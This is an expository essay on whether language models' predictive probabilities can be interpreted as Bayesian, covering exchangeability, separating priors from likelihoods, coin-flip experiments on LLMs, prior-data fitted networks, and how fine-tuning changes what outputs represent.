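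The uniform prior has the same first three moments (1/2, 1/3 and 1/4) as a prior that puts half its weight on each of the biases $\tfrac12 \pm \tfrac{1}{2\sqrt3}$, or about 0.211 and 0.789. Their fourth moments differ, at 0.2 for the uniform prior and about 0.194 for the other.

| Results so far | Next is heads, uniform prior | Next is heads, two-point prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 |
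| Heads | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Heads, heads | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Heads, heads, heads | 0.800 | 0.778 |
| Heads, heads, tails | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| Ten heads | 0.917 | 0.789 |

The two priors give the same probability to every sequence of up to three tosses. But an observer with the uniform prior believes the bias has a 0.2 probability of being between 0.4 and 0.6, while an observer with the two-point prior rules this out.

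Longer sequences reduce the ambiguity but don't eliminate it. A prior on 50 suitably chosen biases agrees with the uniform prior on the probability of every sequence of up to 99 tosses. But neighbouring biases in that prior are at most about 0.03 apart, so the two priors give nearly the same weight to any broad range of biases, and the remaining ambiguity matters little to an outsider who only wants to know whether the coin is roughly fair.

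A single prediction reveals much less, because the probability of heads on the next toss equals the posterior mean of the bias. An observer who is certain that the coin is fair and one with a uniform prior both initially give heads a probability of 0.5. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example from linear regression in which two different priors for the coefficients lead to the same best guess for a new case after one observation. The full predictive distribution has one peak under one prior and two under the other, so comparing only the best guesses would not show that the priors differ.

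With a fixed number of items, there may not even be a prior. If a white card and a black card are shuffled and both are dealt, white-black and black-white each have probability 1/2, so the sequence is exchangeable. But no prior over a coin's bias gives this result, because two independent tosses of the same coin always have some chance of matching, and the two cards never match.

### Why ordinary text falls outside the theorem

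"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but have different probabilities, so text isn't exchangeable and de Finetti's theorem doesn't apply to it.

Some researchers apply de Finetti's theorem to token sequences anyway. *An Analysis of Attention via the Lens of Exchangeability* (2022) assumes that the input sequence is exchangeable, uses the theorem to derive a latent variable, and interprets that variable in language as the "meaning" of a paragraph. Words in their ordinary order aren't exchangeable, so the theorem doesn't establish that this latent variable exists, let alone that it is unique. Even so, a paragraph may well have a meaning that helps to predict its words.

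A version of the theorem covers sequences in which order matters to a limited extent. A sequence is Markov exchangeable if its probability depends only on its first item and on how often each item directly follows each other one. As Aswadi and colleagues explain, Diaconis and Freedman showed that if every item keeps recurring, such a sequence behaves as if somebody had drawn a table of transition probabilities from a prior and then used it to generate each item from the one before.

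Text isn't Markov exchangeable either. "The dog bit the man near the river" and "the man near the dog bit the river" begin with the same word and contain exactly the same pairs of neighbouring words, so Markov exchangeability would require them to be equally probable.

The theorem comes closer to applying when a prompt lists independent worked examples, since their order may carry little information. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) examines empirically whether language models treat such lists in a Bayesian way.

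For text in general, researchers assume a latent variable rather than derive one. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) models the pretraining text as a mixture of hidden Markov models, which generate text by moving through unseen states, each with its own next-token probabilities. Under this assumption, a language model that predicts the text well implicitly infers the "concept" behind the prompt. The concept's prior is then how common it is in pretraining, and its likelihood is how probable it makes the prompt.

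This could be a good explanation of why a few examples in a prompt improve a model's predictions, but the same distribution of text can be decomposed in other ways. If we split one concept into two identical ones and divide its prior between them, the probability of every text stays the same. We could also choose a different kind of latent variable, such as the rules by which writers turn beliefs into words, which Wagner and Abend used to describe training text. A description in terms of concepts and one in terms of rules could both be true, and they would give the same network different priors.

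### Two things called a network's prior

So far, "prior" has meant the prior implied by a trained network's predictions, which we can call the in-context prior. Its hypotheses are possible sources of the prompt, such as coins with different biases, and the prompt is the evidence. The network's parameters stay fixed.

People also use "prior" for what a network tends to learn. Here the evidence is the training data, and the hypotheses are the functions from inputs to outputs that the network could end up computing. The architecture, the random starting parameters and the training procedure make some of these functions more likely outcomes than others. We can call this tendency the prior over functions, though the name is partly an analogy, since training doesn't literally multiply a prior by a likelihood.

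Changing the training data from fair coins to bent ones would change the in-context prior but not the prior built into the architecture. Measuring one of these priors therefore doesn't measure the other.

Aswadi and colleagues review experiments in which researchers generate each training sequence by drawing a task, such as a coin with a certain bias, and then sampling data from it. Under log loss, the best possible network gives the Bayesian predictive distribution for the prior from which the researchers drew the tasks. If training used a limited set of tasks, that prior covers only those tasks. A network that matches it is "memorizing". A network is "generalizing" if it predicts as though the task could be any from the wider population that the set came from.

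Memorizing the training tasks minimizes the training loss, but networks moved towards generalizing as the number of tasks grew. Something about the architecture or the training procedure caused this shift, so we would have inferred the wrong in-context prior from the training data alone. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) mentions the same finding and warns that a good average loss is not enough to show that a network behaves in a Bayesian way.

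The two-point prior shows how a network could reach the optimal loss without that determining its in-context prior. Suppose we train a network only on sequences of three tosses, half from a coin with a bias of 0.211 and half from one with a bias of 0.789. A network that memorizes these two biases and one that generalizes to a uniform prior would make the same predictions throughout training, and so have the same loss. They first differ after three heads, when the first gives a probability of 0.778 for another head and the second gives 0.800. The training loss never covers that prompt, because the training sequences end at the third toss. The trained network's prediction there depends on its prior over functions, and could be either of these numbers or a different one.

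### Does the split matter if the predictions agree?

One response is that nothing is missing. De Finetti held that we assign probabilities to observable events, and that parameters are only an intermediate step between past observations and predictions. Fortini and Petrone describe a tradition of statistics built on this idea, which they call "Bayesian learning without the prior", in which the statistician specifies the predictions directly and need never mention a latent variable. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a network really has a uniform prior or really counts like Pólya's urn, because the predictions are the same either way.

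This reply is strong for predictors that agree on every possible sequence. If we only want the network to forecast coin tosses, the uniform prior and the urn are interchangeable, as are θ and its square. The reply is also right that we don't need a latent variable to read a next-token probability as a forecast. The ambiguity about the prior and the likelihood therefore doesn't undermine the argument from the training loss, which was only about what the output represents.

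The reply is weaker when the predictors agree only on the sequences somebody has checked. The predictions from the two priors in the table were indistinguishable for three tosses but differed by almost 0.13 after ten heads. Likewise, an output of 0.5 on the first toss doesn't show whether three heads would move the network's output to 0.8 or leave it at 0.5. These are also differences in predictions, as a defender of the reply could point out, but we often want to know how a system will respond before we have tried every prompt, so we have to extrapolate from the ones we have tried.

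Suppose a clinic starts using the test in a new population where the prior of A is 0.3, while the test performs as before in patients with A and in patients without it. The right output for x = 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.72 in the left-hand column of the earlier table, but only to 0.84 in the right-hand column. Two clinics with identical classifiers, one for each column, would therefore need different corrections, and neither could work out its own from the outputs. Richard and Lippmann's method of adjusting for a new mix of classes avoids this problem only because it assumes each class's share of the training data is known.

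Sometimes the latent variable itself matters. One argument Florens and Simoni give for keeping a parameter that the data can't identify is that the loss may depend on it. The two boxes of coins produced identical tosses, but a casino buying a box has good reason to care whether 40% of the coins have two heads. Another is that the redundant parameter may be the natural place to put information from elsewhere, such as what the manufacturer says about its coins.

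People whose predictions agreed can also come to disagree when they get information from elsewhere. Cara, like Ana, sees one toss of a coin from the box, and it lands tails. Ana's prior for the bent coin was 0.8, and her likelihoods for tails were 0.25 with the bent coin and 0.5 with the other. Cara's prior was 0.5 for each coin, and her likelihoods for tails were 0.4 with the bent coin and 0.2 with the other. After the toss, both give a probability of 2/3 to the coin being bent and 2/3 to heads on the next toss. Before it, they also agreed on the probability of every sequence of up to two tosses.

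Then someone tells them that the box held equal numbers of each coin. Cara already assumed this, so her probabilities don't change. Ana has to replace her prior of 0.8 with 0.5, which lowers her probability for the bent coin to 1/3 and her probability for heads on the next toss from 0.67 to 0.58. To forecast how each would respond, we would have needed to know the prior and the likelihood separately, not just the predictions they led to.

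For a language model, the news about the box is just more text, so we could add it to the prompt and look at the output. The split would help us predict that output only if the network responds as Ana does, by replacing the prior and keeping the likelihood. A network that had learned her answers to coin sequences as a table would have no separate prior to replace, so knowing Ana's prior wouldn't help us predict what it does with the news.

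## What observations could separate the prior from the likelihood?

Ana and Cara gave the same answers until somebody told them what the box held, and their different reactions then revealed their different priors. An experimenter can do the same thing deliberately by changing one ingredient, keeping the others fixed, and observing how the answers change. The most complete theory of which changes are enough to separate the prior from the likelihood comes from research on human perception.

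### What works with human observers

Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, study estimation tasks, such as looking at a tilted bar and turning a knob to match its angle. In their model, an angle θ produces a noisy measurement in the senses:

$$m = F(\theta) + \delta, \qquad J(\theta) = \frac{F'(\theta)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The function $F$ is the encoding, and δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Where $F$ is steep, nearby angles produce clearly different measurements. The Fisher information $J$ measures how finely the senses distinguish angles near θ. The encoding and the noise together determine the likelihood. The observer combines the likelihood with a prior and reports the estimate with the lowest expected loss, where the loss is the size of the error raised to a power $p$. This $L_p$ family includes absolute error ($p=1$) and squared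 error ($p=2$), and $p=0$ stands for reporting the most probable angle.

If we know $p$, we can get the encoding from the spread of the responses. We show two nearby angles many times and measure how often the larger one gets the larger report. The faster this share rises above one half as the angles move apart, the higher $J$ is. This works for any loss in the family, because the loss affects how far each report is from the measurement but not which of two reports is larger.

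The prior comes from the average error. Under squared error and small noise, it is

$$\text{Bias}(\theta) = \frac{1}{J(\theta)}\big(\log \pi(\theta)\big)' + \left(\frac{1}{J(\theta)}\right)'$$

where π is the prior. The first term pulls reports towards angles the observer considers more probable, and the second comes from uneven encoding. Once we know $J$, the prior is the only unknown left. In simulations, 1,000 trials were enough to recover the basic shapes of the prior and the encoding. With more noise, the encoding was still recoverable, but the details of the prior could wash out.

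If we don't know $p$, the prior and the loss can stand in for each other. An observer with prior $\pi_1$ and exponent $p_1$ gives the same responses as one with the same encoding, exponent $p_2$ and prior

$$\pi_2(\theta) \propto \pi_1(\theta)\, J(\theta)^{(p_2-p_1)/4}$$

as long as the noise is small and the same on every trial. (For an observer who reports the most probable angle, the formula needs −1 in place of 0.) Suppose $J$ is four times as high for vertical bars as for diagonal ones. A flat prior with squared error then looks the same as a fourth-power loss with a prior twice as high at vertical. It also looks the same as reporting the most probable angle with a prior about a third as high at vertical. If $J$ is the same everywhere, the extra factor is constant, so the prior is identified even though the loss isn't.

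Changing the noise, by showing the bar more briefly or at lower contrast, usually removes this ambiguity because rival pairs of prior and loss tend to predict different changes in the bias. Hahn and colleagues prove that two small noise levels are enough for almost all models, even if their sizes are unknown. In simulations with one noise level, even 40,000 trials didn't always reveal the exponent. Going from one level to four could help more than doubling the number of trials would.

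They checked this on an existing data set of about 10,000 trials, in which people saw tilted patterns for between 20 and 1,000 milliseconds. With 2,000 trials at a single duration, the log-likelihoods of the best and worst exponents generally differed by less than 5. With 2,000 trials split between two very different durations, the difference could exceed 20. The full data favoured a large exponent, such as 8, and a nearly flat prior, which matched the distribution of angles shown in the experiment. The recovered encoding agreed with discrimination thresholds that other researchers had measured separately.

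The method failed on a data set about judging time intervals. The usual model for such tasks has a lognormal prior and an encoding that follows Weber's law, so the smallest noticeable difference grows in proportion to the interval. Under this model, the prior and the loss can't be separated, however many noise levels are tested. Simulating an experiment with four levels didn't help, but it did help to simulate people who had first adapted to intervals with two common lengths.

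Hahn and colleagues show that such exceptions have zero volume in the space of models, so a randomly chosen model would almost never be one. But this result assumes that the prior and the encoding are drawn independently, and in people they may be related. Under the efficient coding hypothesis, which their own data on angles support, the senses encode common stimuli more finely, which would tie the encoding to the statistics of the environment. The exception is also a standard model in its field, so its rarity among random models gives little reason to dismiss it.

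Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* that a person's loss may include physical effort as well as error. Someone who keeps throwing a ball short may expect nearer targets or may dislike throwing hard.

### What carries over to a network

These results depend on the experimenter knowing the true angle on every trial, which is needed to measure the error. They also depend on a narrow family of models, with a one-dimensional stimulus, Gaussian noise, a power-law loss and an observer whose likelihood matches the real noise. Finally, the responses have to vary, because their spread reveals the encoding.

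The first condition is easy to meet with a network, because a researcher can simulate tosses of a coin with known bias and put the results in a prompt. The loss is also less of a problem for a base model, because its training loss is documented.

The family of models is harder to justify. With people, independent measurements of their thresholds can support an assumed encoding, but there is no obvious equivalent measurement for a language model reading about coins.

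The varying responses have no real counterpart in a pretrained network, which normally gives the same probabilities every time it processes the same prompt. Sampling tokens adds randomness, but only after the network has computed its probabilities, so it resembles motor noise more than sensory noise. Hahn and colleagues show that motor noise needn't prevent identification, but it doesn't reveal the encoding either.

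A researcher can instead add noise to the evidence. Hahn and colleagues considered doing this with people, using displays of many small patches whose orientations scatter around an average. In theory, adding such displays to ordinary ones makes most models identifiable, but in simulations it helped less than varying sensory noise. For a network, the equivalent is to vary the amount or quality of evidence in the prompt.

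Suppose a network predicts numbers drawn from a normal distribution with unknown mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, and its prior for $m$ is normal with mean 0 and variance $t^2$. Before any evidence, it should predict a mean of 0 and a variance of $s^2+t^2$. If this variance is 4, the network might expect noisy observations of a mean close to 0 ($s^2=3$, $t^2=1$) or precise observations of a mean that could be far from 0 ($s^2=1$, $t^2=3$). After it observes a value $x$, its predicted mean is

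$$\frac{t^2}{s^2+t^2}\,x$$

If $x$ is 2, this is 0.5 in one case and 1.5 in the other. A single observation separates the two pairs if one of them is right.

The proviso matters because the network might instead have $s^2=1$ and $t^2=3$ but treat $m$ as drifting. In that case, before each new observation, $m$ shrinks to a third of its value and gains enough new noise to keep its variance at 3.

| Observations so far | $s^2=1$, $t^2=3$, fixed mean | $s^2=3$, $t^2=1$, fixed mean | $s^2=1$, $t^2=3$, drifting mean |
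|---|---|---|---|
| None | mean 0, variance 4 | mean 0, variance 4 | mean 0, variance 4 |
| 2 | mean 1.5, variance 1.75 | mean 0.5, variance 3.75 | mean 0.5, variance 3.75 |
| 2, 2 | mean 1.71 | mean 0.8 | mean 0.53 |

Someone who considered only fixed means would conclude after one observation that the network in the last column had a narrow prior and expected noisy data. Both conclusions would be wrong, and a second observation is enough to show this, but a more flexible kind of drift might take more observations to rule out.

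### Letting the model continue the sequence

We can also use sequences generated by the language model as evidence. A first prediction of 0.5 fits both certainty that the coin is fair and a uniform prior over its bias. If we had the model generate many long sequences of tosses and recorded the share of heads in each, the shares would cluster around one half in the first case and spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the second. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* points out that whole continuations can therefore identify the distribution over the bias.

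This works only if the predictions meet the condition from the previous section, called the martingale property. Here, it means that the predictions don't drift on average as the model reads its own output. For exchangeable data, a Bayesian predictor must have this property, since tosses it generated give it no new information about the coin.

A 2024 study gave models 50 tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and had them generate more. It compared the results with the range expected from a Bayesian reference model with a uniform prior. Over 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within the range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 tosses, the models fell outside it more often. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

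They concluded that in-context learning, which is learning from examples in the prompt, isn't Bayesian in these models. The newest of the models dates from 2023, so the result may not apply to current systems. Long continuations are also a severe test, because a model with a 1% chance of going off track at each toss would do so at least once in 63% of sequences of 100 tosses.

The martingale property doesn't depend on a particular likelihood, although the reference model assumes independent tosses of a coin with a fixed bias. With 50 tosses in the prompt, replacing the uniform reference prior with one strongly favouring tails changed the expected range by only about 0.0001. The test is therefore robust to the choice of prior, but passing it would give almost no evidence about which prior a model had, and Pólya's urn would pass too.

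*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that such failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction but examines how much they increase log loss. A model can violate exchangeability and still have nearly the same total log loss as a Bayesian reference on the sequences of interest. The paper therefore also compares models with non-Bayesian rules, including Laplace's rule of adding one to each count. For coin tosses, however, Laplace's rule gives the same predictions as Bayesian updating from a uniform prior.

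*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) drops the assumption of exchangeability and applies the martingale property to a model's successive answers to one question. If the property holds, the distribution of the predictions' long-run limit serves as a measure of the model's uncertainty. This method doesn't assume a likelihood, but it produces a single distribution that nobody has split into a prior and a likelihood.

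### Coin-flip prompts

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, fitting a Bayesian model to the probabilities themselves. They asked several openly available models to complete 50 variants of prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. Telling base models how often the coin landed on heads made little difference, and they generally kept giving heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Showing them example tosses worked better. Three tosses in the prompt brought the predictions considerably closer to the coin's true bias, although even 100 didn't close the gap entirely.

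Gupta and colleagues call the initial preference for heads the model's prior. But a first prediction of 0.7 for heads gives only the prior's mean. In the Beta family, the constants $a$ and $b$ act like counts of imaginary heads and tails seen in advance, and both $a = 7, b = 3$ and $a = 0.7, b = 0.3$ give a mean of 0.7. After a single tail, the probability of heads falls to 0.64 under the first prior and 0.35 under the second.

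To study updating, they gave the models 100 tosses, the first 50 from a coin with a bias of 0.75 and the rest from one with a bias of 0.25. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which assumes a fixed bias and adds 1 to $a$ after heads or to $b$ after tails, didn't fit the models' predictions well. The fit improved when they multiplied both counts by a factor γ before each addition, so that older tosses counted for less. This discount limits the sum of the counts to about $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the long run, which we can read as the length of the model's memory.

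| Model | Best-fitting γ | Memory, in tosses |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayesian updating and that most deviations come from poor priors rather than faulty updates. They note that they aren't claiming the models are explicitly Bayesian. Still, a memory of two tosses is a large departure from Bayesian updating about a coin with a fixed bias, which counts every toss equally.

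The discount could be much closer to correct updating about a coin whose bias keeps changing, and the bias in this experiment did change. It could therefore be an updating error or reflect the model's use of a different likelihood. The paper's conclusion that priors are mainly to blame depends on which likelihood is the right standard, much as the drifting mean in the earlier example could be mistaken for a narrow prior.

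*BayesBench* (2026) compares models' estimates of a coin's bias with those from a uniform prior, over 100 tosses revealed one at a time. It asked the models to predict the next flip and used their probability of answering "heads" as the estimate. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones frequently moved too far towards 0 or 1. But on Wagner and Abend's account, being asked to predict the next flip calls for a guess, so the larger models may look overconfident only because they are guessing well.

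### Priors from chains of prompts

Psychologists also measure priors with iterated learning, in which each answer determines the next question. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied it to GPT-4. They told the model how many of 10 coin tosses had landed heads and asked how many heads to expect in 100 more. If it answered 60, they simulated 10 new tosses with a 0.6 probability of heads and put that result in a fresh prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps each.

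In theory, the answers end up distributed according to the model's prior, wherever the chain starts, if each answer is a random draw from the model's posterior and the new data come from the same likelihood that the model uses. The experimenters chose the likelihood used to generate the data. For coins, the binomial distribution is an obvious choice. When they asked how long a man of a given age would live, they drew each new age uniformly between 1 and the last predicted lifespan. If GPT-4 had assumed a different relationship between ages and lifespans, the chains would generally have settled on something other than its prior.

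The coin chains produced a U-shaped distribution, with most biases close to 0 or 1, and Zhu and Griffiths note that experiments on people have given similar results. They also elicited priors for the strength of causes and tested whether these predicted GPT-4's other causal judgements. For causes that produce an effect, the average error was 0.19 with the elicited prior and 0.21 with a uniform one. For causes that prevent an effect, the error was 0.27 with the elicited prior and 0.26 with the uniform one, although the elicited prior's predictions correlated better with the judgements.

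*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows that the U shape can appear without any prior. Suppose the model repeats the observed share, answering 60 after 6 heads in 10 tosses. If each new set of tosses is simulated from the previous answer, the number of heads changes at random until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. A chain that starts at 6 heads has a 60% chance of ending at 10. The final distribution therefore depends on where the chains start, whereas a distribution that reflected a prior would not.

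Cui and Yu ran this test on six models, not including the original GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini's results depended on the starting value just as they would if the model repeated the observed share. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct each gave the same distribution from every starting value, but none of these distributions was U-shaped. Those of the two Claude models centred on 0.5. Nearly all of GPT-4o's chains ended at heads because the model avoided predicting zero heads. Cui and Yu attribute this mainly to the procedure and not to a belief that coins always land heads. For lifespans, none of the six models' distributions depended on the starting value.

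A model can pass this test and still give a misleading picture of its prior. Suppose a model with a uniform prior always reports the mean of its posterior instead of a random draw. Its chains also stop depending on where they started, but its answers settle into a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.29 for the uniform prior. A researcher who took that distribution to be the prior would wrongly infer that the model assigned low probability to extreme biases. Inferring a prior from iterated prompting therefore requires assuming a decision rule as well as a likelihood, and the training record doesn't specify that rule for fine-tuned models like these.

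*AutoElicit* (2024) states its assumption about the model family in the prompt, which specifies a type of predictive model, such as a linear one. It then fits that model's parameters to the language model's predictions with and without data in the prompt. The parameters fitted without data give a prior, and those fitted with data give a posterior. If a linear model can't reproduce the predictions, the language model probably isn't using one, so this method can catch at least some wrong assumptions.

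### Networks trained on a known prior

Researchers do not have to infer the prior and the likelihood if they choose both before training. A *prior-data fitted network* trains only on data sets simulated from the chosen prior and likelihood, learning to predict a missing label in each. Its best output under log loss is the Bayesian predictive distribution for that prior, as in the experiments that Aswadi and colleagues review. *Position* (2025) explains that the network learns to output this distribution directly, without first constructing a posterior over the latent variables.

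Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, tested how closely trained networks match Bayesian predictions. They generated labels with small neural networks whose weights they drew from a normal distribution, and computed reference predictions with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples from the posterior. The trained networks followed the reference closely, and the remaining errors depended mostly on what was rare in training. The gap was largest for small data sets when all sizes were equally common in training, but largest for big data sets when training favoured small ones.

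Some error persisted in larger networks. Separately trained networks gave different outputs, and averaging several of them improved predictions. These differences reveal only part of the error, though, because two networks can both output 0.8 when the right answer is 0.7. Hülskamp and colleagues could measure this shared error only where they had a reference.

This is the best evidence that training under log loss can produce nearly Bayesian predictions, and it doesn't require guessing the likelihood. But it compares only predictions, so it confirms the combined effect of the prior and the likelihood, not that the network represents either. These networks would be good for testing the methods above, because we could check whether iterated prompting or curve fitting recovers the prior the researchers used.

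A researcher who knows the prior can still test a network against the wrong standard. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) shows that commonly used priors link the inputs to the rule that generates the labels. Suppose half of all simulated clinics have only old patients, of whom 80% are ill, and the other half have only young patients, of whom 20% are ill. The network should predict a 0.8 probability of illness for an old patient from an unknown clinic, because the patient's age reveals which kind of clinic it is. A researcher who assumed that age was unrelated to the clinic would expect 0.5 and might conclude that the network had failed to apply Bayes' rule. The difference between the two predictions disappears once the labelled examples in the prompt identify the task. The paper finds that the link between inputs and labelling rule also affects martingale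 checks.

### Does anything inside apply Bayes' rule?

All these tests measure whether predictions look Bayesian. In *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, Xue and Rahnev (2026) want psychologists to also test a narrower claim, that the mind's algorithms explicitly use Bayes' rule. They count an algorithm as using the rule even if its prior is wrong, but not if it reaches similar answers by another method. For example, a person judging a faint image might use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each category, or might just compare the strength of an impression with a threshold.

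If Bayesian and non-Bayesian models predict the same responses, researchers need other data to tell them apart. Xue and Rahnev therefore recommend simple tasks with many conditions. For example, they suggest a task about tilted patterns that combines four priors, four reward schemes and four levels of contrast, giving 64 conditions. Studies of people's confidence in what they see, including Xue and Rahnev's own, have so far favoured non-Bayesian models, though the two call this evidence preliminary.

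We could adapt the design for a language model by describing four boxes with different shares of bent coins and four degrees of bending, and asking each time for the probability that a coin which landed tails is bent. Under Bayes' rule,

$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = \log(\text{prior odds}) + \log(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

If the prior depends only on the box and the likelihood only on the degree of bending, seven numbers determine all 16 answers. A network whose answers fit this pattern would be treating the prior and likelihood as separable. We could still add a constant to every prior term and subtract it from every likelihood term without changing the answers, but a prompt with no toss fixes the constant, because the likelihood ratio is then 1.

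The design works only if the network uses the description of the box, and the base models Gupta and colleagues tested mostly ignored such statements. A fit wouldn't prove that the network adds two quantities, because a stored table of 16 correct answers would produce the same pattern. A table would be less plausible if the fit also held for new combinations of box and coin.

Errors can also provide a clue. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant, in *Bayesian models and neural networks*, describe amortised inference, in which a network learns to produce the answers Bayes' rule would give instead of working out each one afresh. A small network trained this way does better on kinds of problem it has met often, and people also reason better about probabilities when the scenario is believable. A procedure that applied the rule afresh each time would be less likely to depend on familiarity. Prior-data fitted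 networks learn by amortisation, and their errors on data sets of rare sizes are consistent with such a dependence. On Xue and Rahnev's criterion, these networks could match every Bayesian prediction and still not count as using Bayes' rule explicitly.

With a network, unlike a person, we can also look inside and read every parameter. This doesn't settle the matter by itself, as the simplest case shows. Griffiths and colleagues prove that a one-layer classifier with yes-or-no inputs can be exactly equivalent to Bayes' rule with independent features. Its output is an S-shaped function of a constant $w_0$ plus a weight for each feature that is present, and the constant is

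$$w_0 = \log\frac{P(y{=}1)}{P(y{=}0)} + \sum_j \log\frac{P(x_j{=}0 \mid y{=}1)}{P(x_j{=}0 \mid y{=}0)}$$

The number $w_0$ is the sum of the prior log odds and part of the log likelihood ratio. For the medical test from the previous section, with outputs of 0.9 and 0.3, $w_0=-0.85$. With a prior of 0.60, this is the sum of 0.41 from the prior and −1.25 from the likelihood. With a prior of 0.42, it is the sum of −0.32 and −0.52. The two clinics' classifiers would have identical parameters, so you couldn't tell which prior applied by inspecting them.

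A language model that reads about the box and then about the toss might represent the two separately, at least for a few steps of its computation. Gupta and colleagues found that the amount of attention the model paid to different groups of tosses had almost no correlation with how good its estimates were. An intervention would be more informative. Suppose researchers found an internal state that varied with the stated share of bent coins but not with the tosses. They could replace it with the state from a prompt about a different box and leave everything else unchanged. If the network stores a separate prior there, the log odds of its answers should shift by the same amount whatever the toss showed. If it has only learned which answers go with which prompts, we have no reason to expect such a regular shift.

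## What do outputs mean after fine-tuning with another objective?

Most language models in use have been fine-tuned after pretraining, on other data or with another objective. The argument from the training loss then needs a new second premise for each stage, because the best output under log loss on ordinary text may be poor under the new objective.

### Log loss on selected responses

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the log loss but changes the training texts. Developers collect the kind of responses they want, often by paying people to write them, and train the model to predict them. The proof for pretraining still applies, but $q$ is now the distribution of the selected responses, so the output is a forecast of the next token in such a response.

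*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of why developers want this. If half of all people believe a misconception, a good forecast of their text repeats it half the time, but developers don't want a model to repeat it in half of its answers. If the chosen writers all know better, the best output after fine-tuning gives the misconception a probability of 0. The best output for the coin again depends on whether the writers report tosses or guess, which the developers now decide.

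Developers can also fine-tune a model on a selection of existing responses. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model answers "heads" at the same rate, and its developers keep only the correct answers. They keep 70% of the "heads" answers and 30% of the "tails" answers, so the share of "heads" among those they keep is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.84. A model trained on these answers should give "heads" a probability of 0.84, and a second round of the same procedure raises this to 0.93, although the coin still lands heads 70% of the time.

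The responses can also come from another model. As with model-written text in pretraining, any reward used to train that model then affects the new model's probabilities, even if the new model was trained only with log loss.

### Reward alone

In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, and a rule or a second network gives each one a score, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring responses more probable. The resulting distribution over outputs is called a policy.

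Suppose a right answer about the coin earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the model says "heads" with probability $p$, its expected reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$. This is the same as the expected linear score, so the best output is again $p=1$, which doesn't reveal the coin's bias. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that even a reward that captured people's preferences perfectly would be highest, on average, for a model that always gave the single best response.

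If several responses tie for best, the objective doesn't determine their relative probabilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that varies its correct answers. The probabilities of the different correct answers then depend on the initial model and the course of training.

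### Reward with a penalty

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the base model or a version of it after supervised fine-tuning. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the reference model gives to response $y$, $\pi(y)$ the probability after fine-tuning, $r(y)$ the expected reward, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. For one prompt, the objective is

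$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, both sums fit under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators don't add up to one, so we divide them by their total, $Z$, to get a distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

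The term $\beta\log Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$. The remaining sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if $\pi=\pi^*$. The best output distribution is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference probability times the exponentiated reward, rescaled to sum to 1. Dymetman derives the formula this way, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it with a Lagrange multiplier.

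Take the coin again, with a reference model that correctly gives "heads" 0.7 and a penalty weight of 0.1. The expected rewards are 0.7 for "heads" and 0.3 for "tails", so the best odds for "heads" are

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times e^{(0.7-0.3)/0.1} = 2.33\times 54.6 \approx 127$$

which is a probability of about 0.992. With a penalty weight of 1 it would be 0.78, and with 0.01 it would be practically 1. The output is now partly a forecast, inherited from the reference model, and partly a choice, and the penalty weight sets the balance.

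The result is easy to interpret in one special case. Dymetman considers a model that gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 to three correct answers and 0.25 to each of two wrong ones. As the penalty weight approaches zero, the best policy's probabilities approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 for the correct answers and 0 for the wrong ones. These are the original model's probabilities given that its answer is correct, so they still describe how often each answer would appear among that model's correct answers.

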